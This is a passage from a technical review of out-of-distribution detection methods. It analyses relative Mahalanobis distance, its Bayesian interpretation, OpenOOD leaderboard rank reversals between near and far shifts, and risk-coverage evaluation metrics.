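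The gains are largest when the network has not been fine-tuned on the task. An untuned network has learned many features that are irrelevant to the task's classes, and these add noise to the plain Mahalanobis distance. For untuned BERT on CLINC, the subtraction adds 16.5 points. MSP has no entry in these rows because an untuned network has no output layer for the classes.

The subtraction also helps when the density model is not Gaussian. Ren and colleagues fitted a neural density model to the CIFAR-100 features, and subtracting a background model of the same kind raised the AUROC from 76.10% to 78.34%, still below the 81.01% from simple Gaussians.

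The relative score also makes it much easier to decide when to stop training. On the DNA data, plain distance got worse as the classifier improved, but the relative score rose with the classifier's accuracy and levelled off when the accuracy did. The person training the network can therefore stop when accuracy stops improving. Plain distance reached an early peak of 77.49% during the fine-tuning of BERT, above the relative score's final 72.04%, but finding that peak requires examples of the novel classes.

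On the fine-tuned ViT, plain distance wins. It leads the relative score by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where the relative score also falls below MSP. It has a slight lead on fine-tuned CLINC as well. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the disruptive features, so that most of the remaining ones help to tell known inputs from novel ones. That would explain why the subtraction stops helping. To see why it can do harm, we need to know exactly what it removes. (For BiT, another pretrained image network, the paper prints identical CIFAR-100 figures with and without fine-tuning. At least one set is probably a mistake, so those figures cannot help to settle the question.)

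### What the subtraction removes

The total scatter of the training features is the sum of two parts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *WDiscOOD*, use the same division to build a different detector. One part is the scatter of inputs around their own class mean, and the other is the scatter of the class means around the overall mean. If B is the covariance matrix of the class means, weighted by class size, then

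Σ₀ = Σ + B

It is always possible to choose directions in feature space, not necessarily perpendicular, along which neither kind of scatter is correlated. Take one such direction, with variance w within classes and variance b between them. Plain distance multiplies a squared deviation in this direction by 1/w. The background distance multiplies it by 1/(w + b). Away from the class means, the relative score therefore gives the squared deviation a weight of

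1/w − 1/(w + b) = (1/w) × b/(w + b)

This is the plain weight times the share of the variance that lies between classes. In the example, the share is 9/10 in the useful dimension and 0 in the others.

With n classes, the means can differ along at most n − 1 of these directions. In all the others, b is 0, so they don't affect the relative score. A CIFAR-10 network with 512 features has at least 503 of these unused directions. This cancellation follows from algebra, so it holds even if the features are not Gaussian.

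The remaining n − 1 combinations of features are the ones a classifier built from the class Gaussians would use to choose between classes. Mahalanobis distance keeps the term −½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f, which MSP loses, but subtracting the background removes most of it. The relative score therefore uses much the same information as a logit-based score, even though it is computed from features. The match is only approximate in practice, because the last layer of a trained network may not agree with the Gaussian classifier.

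The fine-tuned ViT has 768 features, so with ten CIFAR-10 classes the relative score discards at least 759 directions. If those directions held only noise, plain distance should have done worse than the relative score. Plain distance did slightly better, so the directions probably contained some information about which images were new, even on a near shift.

The danger looks greater for house numbers, because the relative score subtracts M₀, the same single-Gaussian distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi found detects them as well as the distance to the nearest class does.

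### The cost on real far shifts

The relative score does no worse than plain distance on house numbers. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) tested both scores on CIFAR-10 networks with 512 features. Against house numbers, plain distance had an AUROC of 91.17% and the relative score had 91.96%. House numbers must therefore also look unusual in the few directions that separate the classes. The far-shifted input in the example was an extreme case because it was completely ordinary in the useful dimension.

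A large loss does appear on ImageNet-1K. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, tested both scores on several networks, with and without first scaling every feature vector to length one. Some of their results, averaged over near and far sets, are below.

| Network | Features | Near: plain | Near: relative | Far: plain | Far: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Unscaled | 55.44% | 76.71% | 74.10% | 86.17% |
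| ResNet-50 | Unit length | 74.71% | 75.75% | 95.13% | 85.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | Unit length | 79.87% | 80.07% | 93.29% | 92.64% |
| Swin-T | Unit length | 78.92% | 79.70% | 93.67% | 92.44% |

On ResNet-50 with scaled features, the subtraction raises the score by 1.0 point on near sets but lowers it by 9.9 points on far sets, to 85.22%. MSP scored almost the same on those far sets, 85.23%. We would expect similar scores if the subtraction leaves only the information that the classifier uses, although a match this close is partly luck.

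The number of directions that cancel may explain why the loss is so much smaller on the other two networks. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and a thousand class means can differ along at most 999 directions, so at least 1,049 directions cancel completely. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T (another transformer) have only 768 features, and a thousand class means can differ along all of them, so no direction has to cancel. But three networks are a small sample, and they differ in other ways too.

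Without scaling, plain distance does badly on ResNet-50, and the subtraction helps on both near and far sets. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces such failures to the length of the feature vectors, which in many networks varies far more than the Gaussian model allows. Long vectors then get high scores and short ones low scores, whether or not the image is familiar. Subtracting the background probably cancels much of this variation, which would explain why scaling the features hardly changes the relative score. The subtraction therefore helps most when the shared directions are noisy. Once scaling has removed that noise, what remains in those directions can be a strong signal of a far shift.

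### Dropping or adding the shared part

Chen and colleagues measured how much signal remains in an ImageNet ResNet-50 after setting aside the 1,000 directions that best separate the classes. They scored each image by its distance from the overall centre in the remaining directions. This distance alone had an average AUROC of 86.56% on six OOD datasets, close to the 86.64% of plain Mahalanobis distance and better than all seven scores that used the classifier's output. The remaining directions had the better FPR@95 on textures and two mixed collections of objects, while the class-separating directions did better on two sets of scenes and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Chen and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum of the distances in the two sets of directions, whereas the relative score would cancel the shared part. The sum reached an average AUROC of 87.23%.

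A detector can also drop the narrow directions, as partial Mahalanobis distance does. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) choose how many directions to keep by a fixed rule instead of a search. They keep the widest directions that together hold 99% of the within-class variance, or 95% if the variance is spread over many directions. They tested this on three pretrained image networks without fine-tuning and on four classification tasks, with one near-shift and one far-shift average for each combination. Their method beat both plain Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance on 22 of the 24 averages. At least ten of those wins were on far-shift averages, so for these networks the narrow directions seem to have been mostly noise even on far shifts. They did not compare their method with the relative score.

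Dropping and subtracting use different criteria for which directions are irrelevant. In the example, every dimension has variance 1 within the classes, so a rule based on that variance cannot distinguish the useful dimension from the others. Subtraction can distinguish it because it also uses the distances between class means. But a rule that drops narrow directions keeps any wide direction that the classes share, so it can detect a far shift there.

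Low-variance directions can also carry useful signal. *MaRS* (2026) measured how far novel medical images deviated in each direction, relative to how much known images varied in that direction. This ratio was on average 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones.

Shin and Kim keep the plain distance unchanged and add a separate signal for near shifts. For each class, they choose 16 directions that are especially active in its training images, then measure how unusual an input is along the directions of its predicted class. They use that class's own covariance matrix and do not subtract a background distance. Adding half of this signal to the plain distance on scaled ResNet-50 features raised near-shift AUROC from 74.71% to 78.23% and far-shift AUROC from 95.13% to 95.45%. Using 16 random directions instead gave no gain on near shifts. On ViT-B/16 and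 Swin-T, however, the same addition lowered far-shift AUROC by 1.0 and 0.7 points.

### A Bayesian reading

Ren and colleagues justified the background Gaussian by analogy with generative models. Linderman and colleagues give it a more exact meaning. They start from a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model with no limit on the number of classes, so the next input can always come from an unseen class. If Nᵢ of the N training inputs are in class i, then under this model the next input belongs to class i with probability Nᵢ/(N + α) and to a new class with probability α/(N + α). A larger α makes new classes more likely.

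The model must also predict what an input from a new class will look like. Suppose class means scatter around μ₀ with covariance B, and inputs scatter around their class mean with covariance Σ. An input from a new class then has mean μ₀ and covariance B + Σ, which is Σ₀. The background Gaussian is therefore the model's prediction for a class it has never seen. When each known class has plenty of training data, the odds that an input belongs to a known class are

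(N₁ g₁(f) + … + Nₙ gₙ(f)) / (α g₀(f))

This is almost the likelihood ratio behind the relative score, except that it adds up the evidence for all the classes, whereas the relative score uses only the best one. Linderman and colleagues prove that when classes are large, equal in size and compact compared with the overall scatter, the logarithm of these odds is close to minus half the relative score plus a constant. The gap is at most log n plus a small error, and is largest when several classes fit an input about equally well. In their CIFAR tests, the two scores' average AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 points on both near and far shifts.

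A user can convert a score in this form into a probability and set a threshold on that probability instead of on an arbitrary scale. Suppose the two classes in the example have 500 training inputs each and α is 100, which makes the prior probability of a new class about one in eleven. The known input at +3 then has a 4% probability of belonging to a new class, and the input at 0 has a 74% probability. The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the choice of α and on how well the Gaussian model fits the data.

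The input that moved by 3 in every shared dimension also gets 4%. Under the model, new classes vary in the shared dimensions exactly as the old ones do, so a large shift there is equally improbable for an old class and a new one and gives no evidence for either. This assumption is reasonable for a new kind of animal in the same collection of photographs, but unjustified for images from a different source, such as house numbers.

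The Bayesian model also lets researchers change its assumptions one at a time. Linderman and colleagues first relaxed the shared covariance matrix, because the covariances of the thousand ImageNet classes differed more than chance would explain. They gave each class its own matrix but pulled the estimates towards a common average, so that classes with little data would not get extreme estimates. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC over the relative score's from 89.83% to 90.63% on near sets and from 92.42% to 93.50% on far sets. On CIFAR-100, it lowered both figures. On ImageNet-1K, it did much worse, probably because a full matrix for each class has too many entries to estimate. A simpler version, which estimated only the variance of each feature and a common scale factor for each class, gained 0.95 points on near ImageNet sets and lost 1.87 on far ones.

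None of these variants changes the assumption about where new classes can appear. Linderman and colleagues suggest that the prediction for new classes could drift from what the training data imply, but they did not test this. A simple version would widen the background Gaussian. If its variance in the shared dimensions of the example were 4 instead of 1, the background distance would cancel only a quarter of the shared sum. Moving an input by 3 in every shared dimension would then raise the relative score by about 675. But three quarters of the noise would also return, and the score would rank the near-shift input above the known one only about 75% of the time.

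## The OpenOOD leaderboard: which detectors really change places

The near and far results that Ren's and Lee's teams reported for Mahalanobis distance came from different networks, so they can suggest a reversal but can't establish one. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running 20 post-hoc detectors, which score inputs to an ordinary classifier without retraining it, on the same networks and test images. Several of these detectors change places between the near and far sets, but plain Mahalanobis distance doesn't, because it performs worse than MSP on both.

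### Four benchmarks

The other 20 of the 40 methods change how the network is trained, for example by adding distorted images or examples of unknown classes. The benchmarks differ in how many classes the network is trained to distinguish.

| Known classes | Network | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, three training runs | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
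| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, three training runs | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18, three training runs | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, one pretrained network | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 has 200 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger ImageNet collection, NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images, and OpenImage-O has images selected from a public photo collection.

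Zhang and colleagues also avoided two practices that had inflated earlier results. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they tuned detectors on OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test sets. They also left out the shrunken versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, whose artefacts make detection trivial. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmark's results for each dataset. With a CIFAR-10 network, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector reaches only 59.6% on TinyImageNet, compared with the 99.5% Lee and colleagues had reported. The networks differ too, but the changes in tuning data and test images probably explain much of the gap.

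### On ImageNet, "near" means "hard to detect"

The benchmark's criterion for nearness has changed. In the first version, Yang and colleagues counted pictures of clothing as near to handwritten digits because the two collections have similar backgrounds. For the CIFAR networks in version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues judged nearness by content and low-level statistics.

The ImageNet grouping is instead based on how difficult each dataset was for existing detectors. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping.

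Low scores on the near ImageNet sets are therefore not evidence that similar content is harder to detect. Similarity does play some part, because SSB-hard consists of classes that resemble the known ones. But the near and far groups are not sharply separated. On ImageNet-200, MSP has an AUROC of 80.4% on SSB-hard and 86.3% on NINCO, the two near sets, and 88.4% on Textures, a far set. The NINCO score is closer to the Textures score than to the SSB-hard score.

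The grouping also describes only the typical detector. Gram, which looks for unusual correlations between features at several layers, does worse on two of the far sets (67.7% on OpenImage-O and 65.3% on iNaturalist) than on NINCO, a near set (69.4%).

A reversal on ImageNet therefore means that detectors rank differently on sets that are hard for most detectors than on sets that are easy for most. Similarity of content may contribute to the reversal, but the CIFAR results are better evidence for that, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR sets by what their images show.

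### Mahalanobis distance stays behind, others cross over

The table gives each detector's lead over MSP in AUROC points, first on near sets and then on far sets. A minus followed by a plus means the detector trails MSP on near sets but beats it on far sets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last layer | −3.8 / −1.0 | −21.6 / −8.4 | −21.4 / −15.4 | −20.6 / −11.0 |
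| Relative Mahalanobis | +1.8 / +1.5 | −0.1 / +5.2 | −0.8 / −2.1 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| ViM | +0.7 / +2.8 | −5.3 / +3.9 | −4.7 / +1.1 | −3.9 / +7.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | +2.6 / +2.2 | −0.1 / +4.6 | −1.8 / +3.0 | −4.9 / +5.0 |
| ASH | −12.8 / −12.2 | −2.1 / +2.8 | −1.0 / +3.8 | +2.2 / +10.5 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance trails MSP on both the near and far averages in all four benchmarks, so the two never change places. The gap is always larger on near sets, which fits what Ren and colleagues found.

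With a CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance doesn't lead MSP even on the house numbers in SVHN. It reaches 91.2% and MSP reaches 91.5%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues had found a 4-point lead with a deeper network. The two detectors still change places for one pair of datasets, with Mahalanobis distance leading by 2.8 points on textures and trailing by 3.6 on CIFAR-100. Whether the ranking reverses for the CIFAR-10 network therefore depends on which dataset represents far shifts.

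The two detectors that clearly change places with MSP are ViM and nearest-neighbour distance. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. On ImageNet-1K, both detectors score below MSP on near sets and above it on far sets, with ViM at 72.08% and 92.68%. ViM also reverses on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, by margins well above the standard deviations across runs. Nearest-neighbour distance reverses on ImageNet-200, but is level with MSP on the near sets for CIFAR-100.

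However, this reversal does not occur with every network. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance has the highest near-shift AUROC of all 20 post-hoc detectors, 90.64%, and also beats MSP on far sets, 92.96% to 90.73%. ViM also beats MSP on both near and far sets.

ASH varies even more. It removes most of the activity in a late layer, simplifies the rest and scores the resulting logits. It leads every other post-hoc detector on both ImageNet-1K lists, with 78.17% and 95.74%, but trails MSP by more than 12 points on both CIFAR-10 lists. On ImageNet-200, ASH and MSP change places between the near-shift and far-shift lists. The two ImageNet benchmarks use the same OOD images, so those images cannot be the only cause of that reversal, and the known classes and the network must matter too.

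This reversal persisted when Zhang and colleagues retrained the ImageNet-200 network with six kinds of data augmentation. Each time, ASH scored below MSP on near sets and above it on far sets. The gap ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 points on near sets and from 1.9 to 5.3 on far sets.

The trade-off is sharper at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet-200, MSP has an FPR@95 (lower is better) of 54.8% on near sets and 35.4% on far sets. Nearest-neighbour distance has 60.2% and 27.3%, and ASH has 64.9% and 27.3%. On near sets, ASH trails MSP by one point in AUROC but by ten points in FPR@95.

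The ranking also depends on which images count as ID. GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of certain gradients in the last layer, trails MSP by 3.1 points on the near ImageNet-1K sets and leads it by 5.0 on the far ones. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images of known classes to the ID side, GradNorm led on both, with 62.70% against 60.79% on near sets and 83.49% against 72.32% on far ones. The reversal disappeared because MSP's scores fell more than GradNorm's, even though the OOD images stayed the same. SHE, which compares features with a stored template for each class, also overtook MSP on the near sets.

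### One dataset can create or hide a reversal

Group averages conceal large differences between datasets. The per-dataset results that Denipitiyage and colleagues list for ImageNet-200 are a good example.

| Detector | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.4% | 86.3% | 92.8% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| ViM | 74.0% | 83.3% | 91.0% | 94.6% | 88.2% |
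| Nearest neighbour | 77.0% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 90.2% |

ViM scores below MSP on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. Its lead on the far average comes entirely from Textures, and without that set the two would not change places. Nearest-neighbour distance has a more consistent lead on the far side, because it beats MSP on all three sets. On the near side it trails MSP almost entirely because of SSB-hard, and the two are nearly level on NINCO.

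On CIFAR-100, ViM beats MSP on digits, house numbers and textures but loses by 3.4 points on the scenes of Places365, which also count as far. The two detectors therefore rank on Places365 as they do on the near sets. Nearest-neighbour distance and MSP tie on average across the near sets, but nearest-neighbour distance is 1.5 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 ahead on TinyImageNet.

Averages can also hide a reversal. With a CIFAR-100 network, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector has the lowest average of all the post-hoc detectors on both near and far sets. But it has the best result of any method listed on handwritten digits (98.2%), which differ obviously in style from the training images, and the worst on CIFAR-10 (43.9%, worse than guessing), which contains similar objects.

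### How often the order changes

So far the comparison has been with MSP. The next table ranks all 19 post-hoc detectors for which Zhang and colleagues report ImageNet-1K results. (The twentieth, OpenGAN, has none.)

| Detector | What it scores | Near AUROC (rank) | Far AUROC (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | Logits, after pruning a late layer | 78.17% (1) | 95.74% (1) |
| ReAct | Logits, after capping large features | 77.38% (2) | 93.67% (2) |
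| Temperature scaling | Recalibrated top probability | 77.14% (3) | 87.56% (13) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | 76.99% (4) | 86.38% (14) |
| KL matching | Probabilities, against a template | 76.64% (5) | 87.60% (12) |
| Maximum logit | Logits | 76.46% (6) | 89.57% (8) |
| MSP | Top probability | 76.02% (7) | 85.23% (15) |
| Energy | Logits | 75.89% (8) | 89.47% (9.5) |
| OpenMax | Estimated probability of an unknown class | 74.77% (9) | 89.26% (11) |
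| ODIN | Top probability, after perturbing the input | 74.75% (10) | 89.47% (9.5) |
| SHE | Features, against a template | 73.78% (11) | 90.92% (5) |
| DICE | Logits, after thinning the last layer | 73.07% (12) | 90.95% (4) |
| GradNorm | Gradients | 72.96% (13) | 90.25% (6) |
| ViM | Features and logits | 72.08% (14) | 92.68% (3) |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | 71.10% (15) | 90.18% (7) |
| Gram | Features at several layers | 61.70% (16) | 79.71% (16) |
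| Mahalanobis, last layer | Features | 55.44% (17) | 74.25% (17) |
| RankFeat | Logits, after altering the features | 50.99% (18) | 53.93% (19) |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | Features at several layers | 49.67% (19) | 67.52% (18) |

Eight detectors beat MSP on far sets but lose to it on near sets, and none does the opposite. The eight include ODIN, OpenMax, DICE and energy, which loses on the near sets by only 0.13 points. These four all work from the classifier's output. Relative Mahalanobis distance works from features but ranks close to temperature scaling on both lists, so the split between logit-based and feature-based scores explains only part of the pattern. Its formula explains its rank better than the label "feature-based" does, because subtracting the background distance leaves mostly the information a classifier would use.

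A rank correlation sums up how far the two lists agree. It is 1 if they have the same order, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n detectors, and with d the difference between a detector's two ranks, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

ViM is 14th on near sets and 3rd on far ones, so it adds 11² = 121 to the sum. All 19 detectors together give 659.5, and the correlation is about 0.42. This figure is calculated from the published table; Zhang and colleagues do not report it. (The formula is slightly off when two detectors tie, as energy and ODIN do, but correcting for ties also gives 0.42.) Adding the seven retrained methods that have ImageNet-1K results raises the correlation only to 0.43.

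The agreement comes from the detectors at the top and bottom of the table. ASH and ReAct lead both the near and far lists, and the same four detectors come last on both. Among the other 13, the correlation is about −0.81, so detectors that do better on near sets tend to do worse on far ones.

The −0.81 correlation among the middle 13 needs careful interpretation, because dropping detectors that sit at the same extreme in both rankings is bound to lower the correlation. If the middle 13 were in random order, the six at the ends would still produce a correlation of about 0.68 across all 19. The observed correlation is 0.42, so the middle group is negatively correlated rather than randomly ordered. But many of the 13 are variations on the same few ideas, and all were run on a single network, so the −0.81 applies to this table and can't be used to predict how another set of detectors would behave.

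Counting pairs avoids dropping any detectors. The 19 detectors form 171 pairs, and 63 of them change order between the near and far sets. In 42 of those 63, the two detectors are at least one point apart on both lists. All but one of the 63 are within the middle group, which has only 78 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues describe the same results differently. They plot near against far AUROC, call the two roughly proportional, and conclude that an improvement on one is likely to help with the other. The AUROC values support this, with an ordinary correlation of about 0.90 across the 19 detectors. But that correlation depends heavily on the four weak detectors, which score far below the rest on both kinds of shift. Replacing a very poor detector with a decent one will probably help on both, while choosing among decent ones often means trading some performance on one for performance on the other.

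### More known classes, less agreement

The same calculation is possible for the other three benchmarks. *RankOOD* adds two post-hoc detectors and includes OpenGAN, for a total of 22 detectors. The last column excludes detectors that score more than ten points below MSP on near sets, to limit the influence of very weak ones.

| Known classes | Detectors | Rank correlation | Without weak detectors |
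|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22 | 0.93 | 0.86 (17 left) |
| CIFAR-100 | 22 | 0.61 | 0.04 (16 left) |
| ImageNet-200 | 22 | 0.61 | −0.01 (16 left) |
| ImageNet-1K | 19 | 0.42 | −0.18 (15 left) |

With ten known classes, a good near-shift detector is usually a good far-shift detector too, but with a hundred or more, a competitive detector's near rank barely predicts its far rank. The −0.18 correlation for ImageNet-1K is weaker than the −0.81 because it includes ASH and ReAct.

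The number of classes may not be the cause, since the images also change between benchmarks, as do some of the networks and OOD sets. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. It used CLIP without any training on the task, so that the model classified each image by matching it to written class names, and varied the number of ImageNet classes on the list while keeping the OOD sets the same. As the list grew, the maximum logit fell further behind a softmax score that works like MSP, so a longer list of classes can change how detectors compare. The direction may be specific to CLIP, since the maximum logit does not get worse relative to MSP as the number of classes rises in the trained networks of Zhang and colleagues.

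De la Jara and colleagues also compared seven such detectors across 17 sets of known classes, some of them paired with the near and far sets of *OpenOOD v1.5*. The best detector changed repeatedly, and every detector had an FPR@95 above 80% on at least one set. On 200 bird species, the maximum logit had an FPR@95 of about 2%, compared with 23% for the softmax score, but the softmax score did better on ImageNet. The order can therefore change with the known classes, not only with whether the new images are near or far.

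### Newer methods that retrain the network

Denipitiyage and colleagues compare their own method with 34 earlier ones. For the methods that the two papers share, the averages match those of Zhang and colleagues, so the new tables extend the leaderboard without replicating it independently. They do not cover ImageNet-1K, where the negative correlation appeared. (Some of the tables label ImageNet-200 as TinyImageNet, which is a different dataset.)

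Their method, RankOOD, relies on a classifier's tendency to rank the losing classes in a typical order. An image of a cat, for example, might usually score higher for dog than for truck. RankOOD trains the network to keep a fixed order for each class and treats departures from that order as a sign of novelty. The table gives the lead over MSP for RankOOD and four other methods that change the training, again with near sets first.

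| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankOOD | +2.2 / +2.5 | +0.4 / +5.9 | +2.0 / +2.0 |
| CRAFT | +3.1 / +3.2 | +0.6 / +4.3 | +0.3 / +0.8 |
| LogitNorm | +4.3 / +6.0 | −1.8 / +3.8 | −0.7 / +2.9 |
| Generalized ODIN | +1.1 / +4.8 | −3.1 / +7.9 | −6.1 / +2.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | +6.8 / +5.3 | +8.0 / +3.7 | +1.5 / −1.1 |

RankOOD and CRAFT, an earlier method that also uses the order of the classes, beat MSP on all six averages. Some of the margins are no larger than the variation between runs, but neither method gains on far shifts by doing worse on near ones. LogitNorm, which keeps the logits from growing during training, and Hsu and colleagues' *Generalized ODIN* show the familiar pattern of beating MSP on both kinds of shift with ten classes but losing to it on near sets with a hundred or two hundred. Averaged across the three benchmarks, Generalized ODIN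 has the best far-shift score of all the methods but a lower near-shift score than MSP.

Outlier Exposure reverses in the opposite direction on ImageNet-200, gaining on near sets and losing on far ones. It trains the network to be unsure about extra images from unknown classes, and Zhang and colleagues found that such training helps mainly when the test images resemble the extra ones. In the CIFAR-100 results, Outlier Exposure reaches 99.9% on TinyImageNet, which resembles its extra training images, but 76.7% on CIFAR-10, where MSP reaches 78.5%. Its eight-point lead on the near average therefore comes entirely from TinyImageNet.

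## Near, middle and far sets scored by the errors a detector prevents

The OpenOOD rankings depend on where Zhang and colleagues drew the line between near and far. They also reflect only how well a detector separates new classes from known ones, although a classifier makes mistakes on known classes too. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sorted the test sets into near, middle and far using a separate network, and scored detectors by the errors that remain after a system rejects the inputs with the lowest confidence scores.

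The paper compared VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, or a version of CIFAR-100 that merges its 100 classes into 20 broader ones. An expanded version covers 22 scores, with five training runs per setting and no tuning on OOD data.

### Risk and coverage with ten inputs

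Coverage is the share of inputs a system accepts, and risk is the share of those accepted inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a classifier gets three of ten inputs wrong, and two detectors rank the inputs from most to least trusted. Detector A ranks the errors 2nd, 9th and 10th, and detector B ranks them 5th, 7th and 8th.

| Inputs accepted | Errors accepted, A | Risk, A | Errors accepted, B | Risk, B |
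|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 9 | 2 | 22.2% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 3 | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC), computed here as the average of the ten risks, is 0.224 for A and 0.166 for B. Lower is better, so B ranks above A on this measure.

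One confident mistake raises A's AURC sharply. Moving an error from 2nd place to 1st adds 0.1 to the area, while moving one from 10th to 9th adds only 0.011. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that AURC did not meet their requirements for such a measure and proposed the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, AUGRC. It divides the accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number accepted, so it averages the probability that an input is both wrong and accepted. In the example, AUGRC is the sum of the errors in each row divided by 100, which is 0.12 for A and 0.13 for B, so A scores better. Moving an error up one place always adds 0.01 to AUGRC.

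For one classifier and one set of inputs, AUGRC and AUROC always rank detectors the same way, though AURC can rank them differently. Pairing each error with each correct input gives 21 pairs, and a detector misranks a pair if it gives the error higher confidence. A misranks six pairs and B seven. AUGRC is the number of misranked pairs plus 6, divided by 100, where the 6 depends only on the number of errors. If we treat the errors as the inputs to detect, AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, which is 71% for A and 67% for B.

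Claros Olivares and Brockmeier ran two separate tests. The first used only known classes and counted the classifier's mistakes as errors. The second added novel images, all of which counted as errors, and dropped the known images that the classifier got wrong, so that flagging them could not improve a detector's result. On this second test, AUGRC measures almost the same thing as AUROC. Where the results differ from OpenOOD's, the networks, the choice of detectors and the grouping of the test sets are therefore more likely reasons than the metric.

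### House numbers move to the middle

To group the test sets, they passed all the images through CLIP, which places images and text in one feature space, and computed four distances from the known data. The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of whole collections, and the maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar images are within and between collections. The other two measure how far each image lies from the nearest known class's average image and from the nearest known class name. A clustering algorithm then sorted the sets into three groups.

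| Known classes | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | SVHN, iSUN, LSUN (cropped and resized) | Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100, with 100 or 20 classes | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | SVHN, iSUN, LSUN (cropped and resized) | Textures, Places365 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, iSUN, LSUN (cropped and resized) | Textures, Places365 | SVHN |

Unlike OpenOOD's ImageNet groups, these groups do not depend on how well any detector performs. But they put SVHN's house numbers, which Lee and colleagues used as a far shift, in the middle group for every CIFAR network, while Textures and Places365 stay far. For a TinyImageNet network the order reverses, and SVHN becomes the only far set.

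Regrouping the datasets can change a near/far ranking without any change in the detectors. The CLIP-based far group for CIFAR-100 keeps only Textures, where ViM beat MSP on OpenOOD, and Places365, where ViM did worse. ViM would therefore rank above MSP on this far group only if its lead on Textures were larger than its deficit on Places365.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also regrouped their results into OpenOOD's near and far groups. On the transformer with CIFAR-100 as the known data, eight scores were statistically tied for the lead on the single far group. With three groups, one score led on the middle sets, and two others shared the lead on the far sets. A near/far split can therefore hide a change of winner within "far". However, each far group contains only one or two datasets, so its winners may suit those images rather than distant images in general.

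The middle group includes the resized LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues had left out because of their artefacts. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier warn that CLIP may measure distance poorly for fine distinctions, such as variants of aircraft, and that its distances need not match what confuses the classifier.

### Ranks and statistical ties

AURC and AUGRC values differ greatly between datasets, so the comparison uses ranks. Each combination of test set, training method, known classes and measure forms a block, and every score gets a rank within each block. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With k scores, N blocks and average ranks r₁ to r_k, its statistic is

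12N / (k(k + 1)) × [(r₁ − (k + 1)/2)² + … + (r_k − (k + 1)/2)²]

Suppose three scores have rank totals of 17, 24 and 31 over twelve blocks, so their average ranks are about 1.42, 2.00 and 2.58. The statistic is about 8.2, above the 5% limit of 5.99, so the scores are unlikely to be equally good.

Conover's test then compares the scores in pairs. In this example, two totals must be about 8.6 apart to count as different. The best and worst scores differ, but the middle score is tied with both. An algorithm therefore groups the scores so that every pair within a group is tied, which gives two overlapping groups here. The top group contains the best and middle scores.

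Across 48 combinations of training method, known classes and near, middle or far sets in the paper, the top group under AUGRC contained an average of 2.5 of the 20 scores compared. Under FPR@95, the top group averaged 4.1 scores and included the AUGRC winner 83% of the time.

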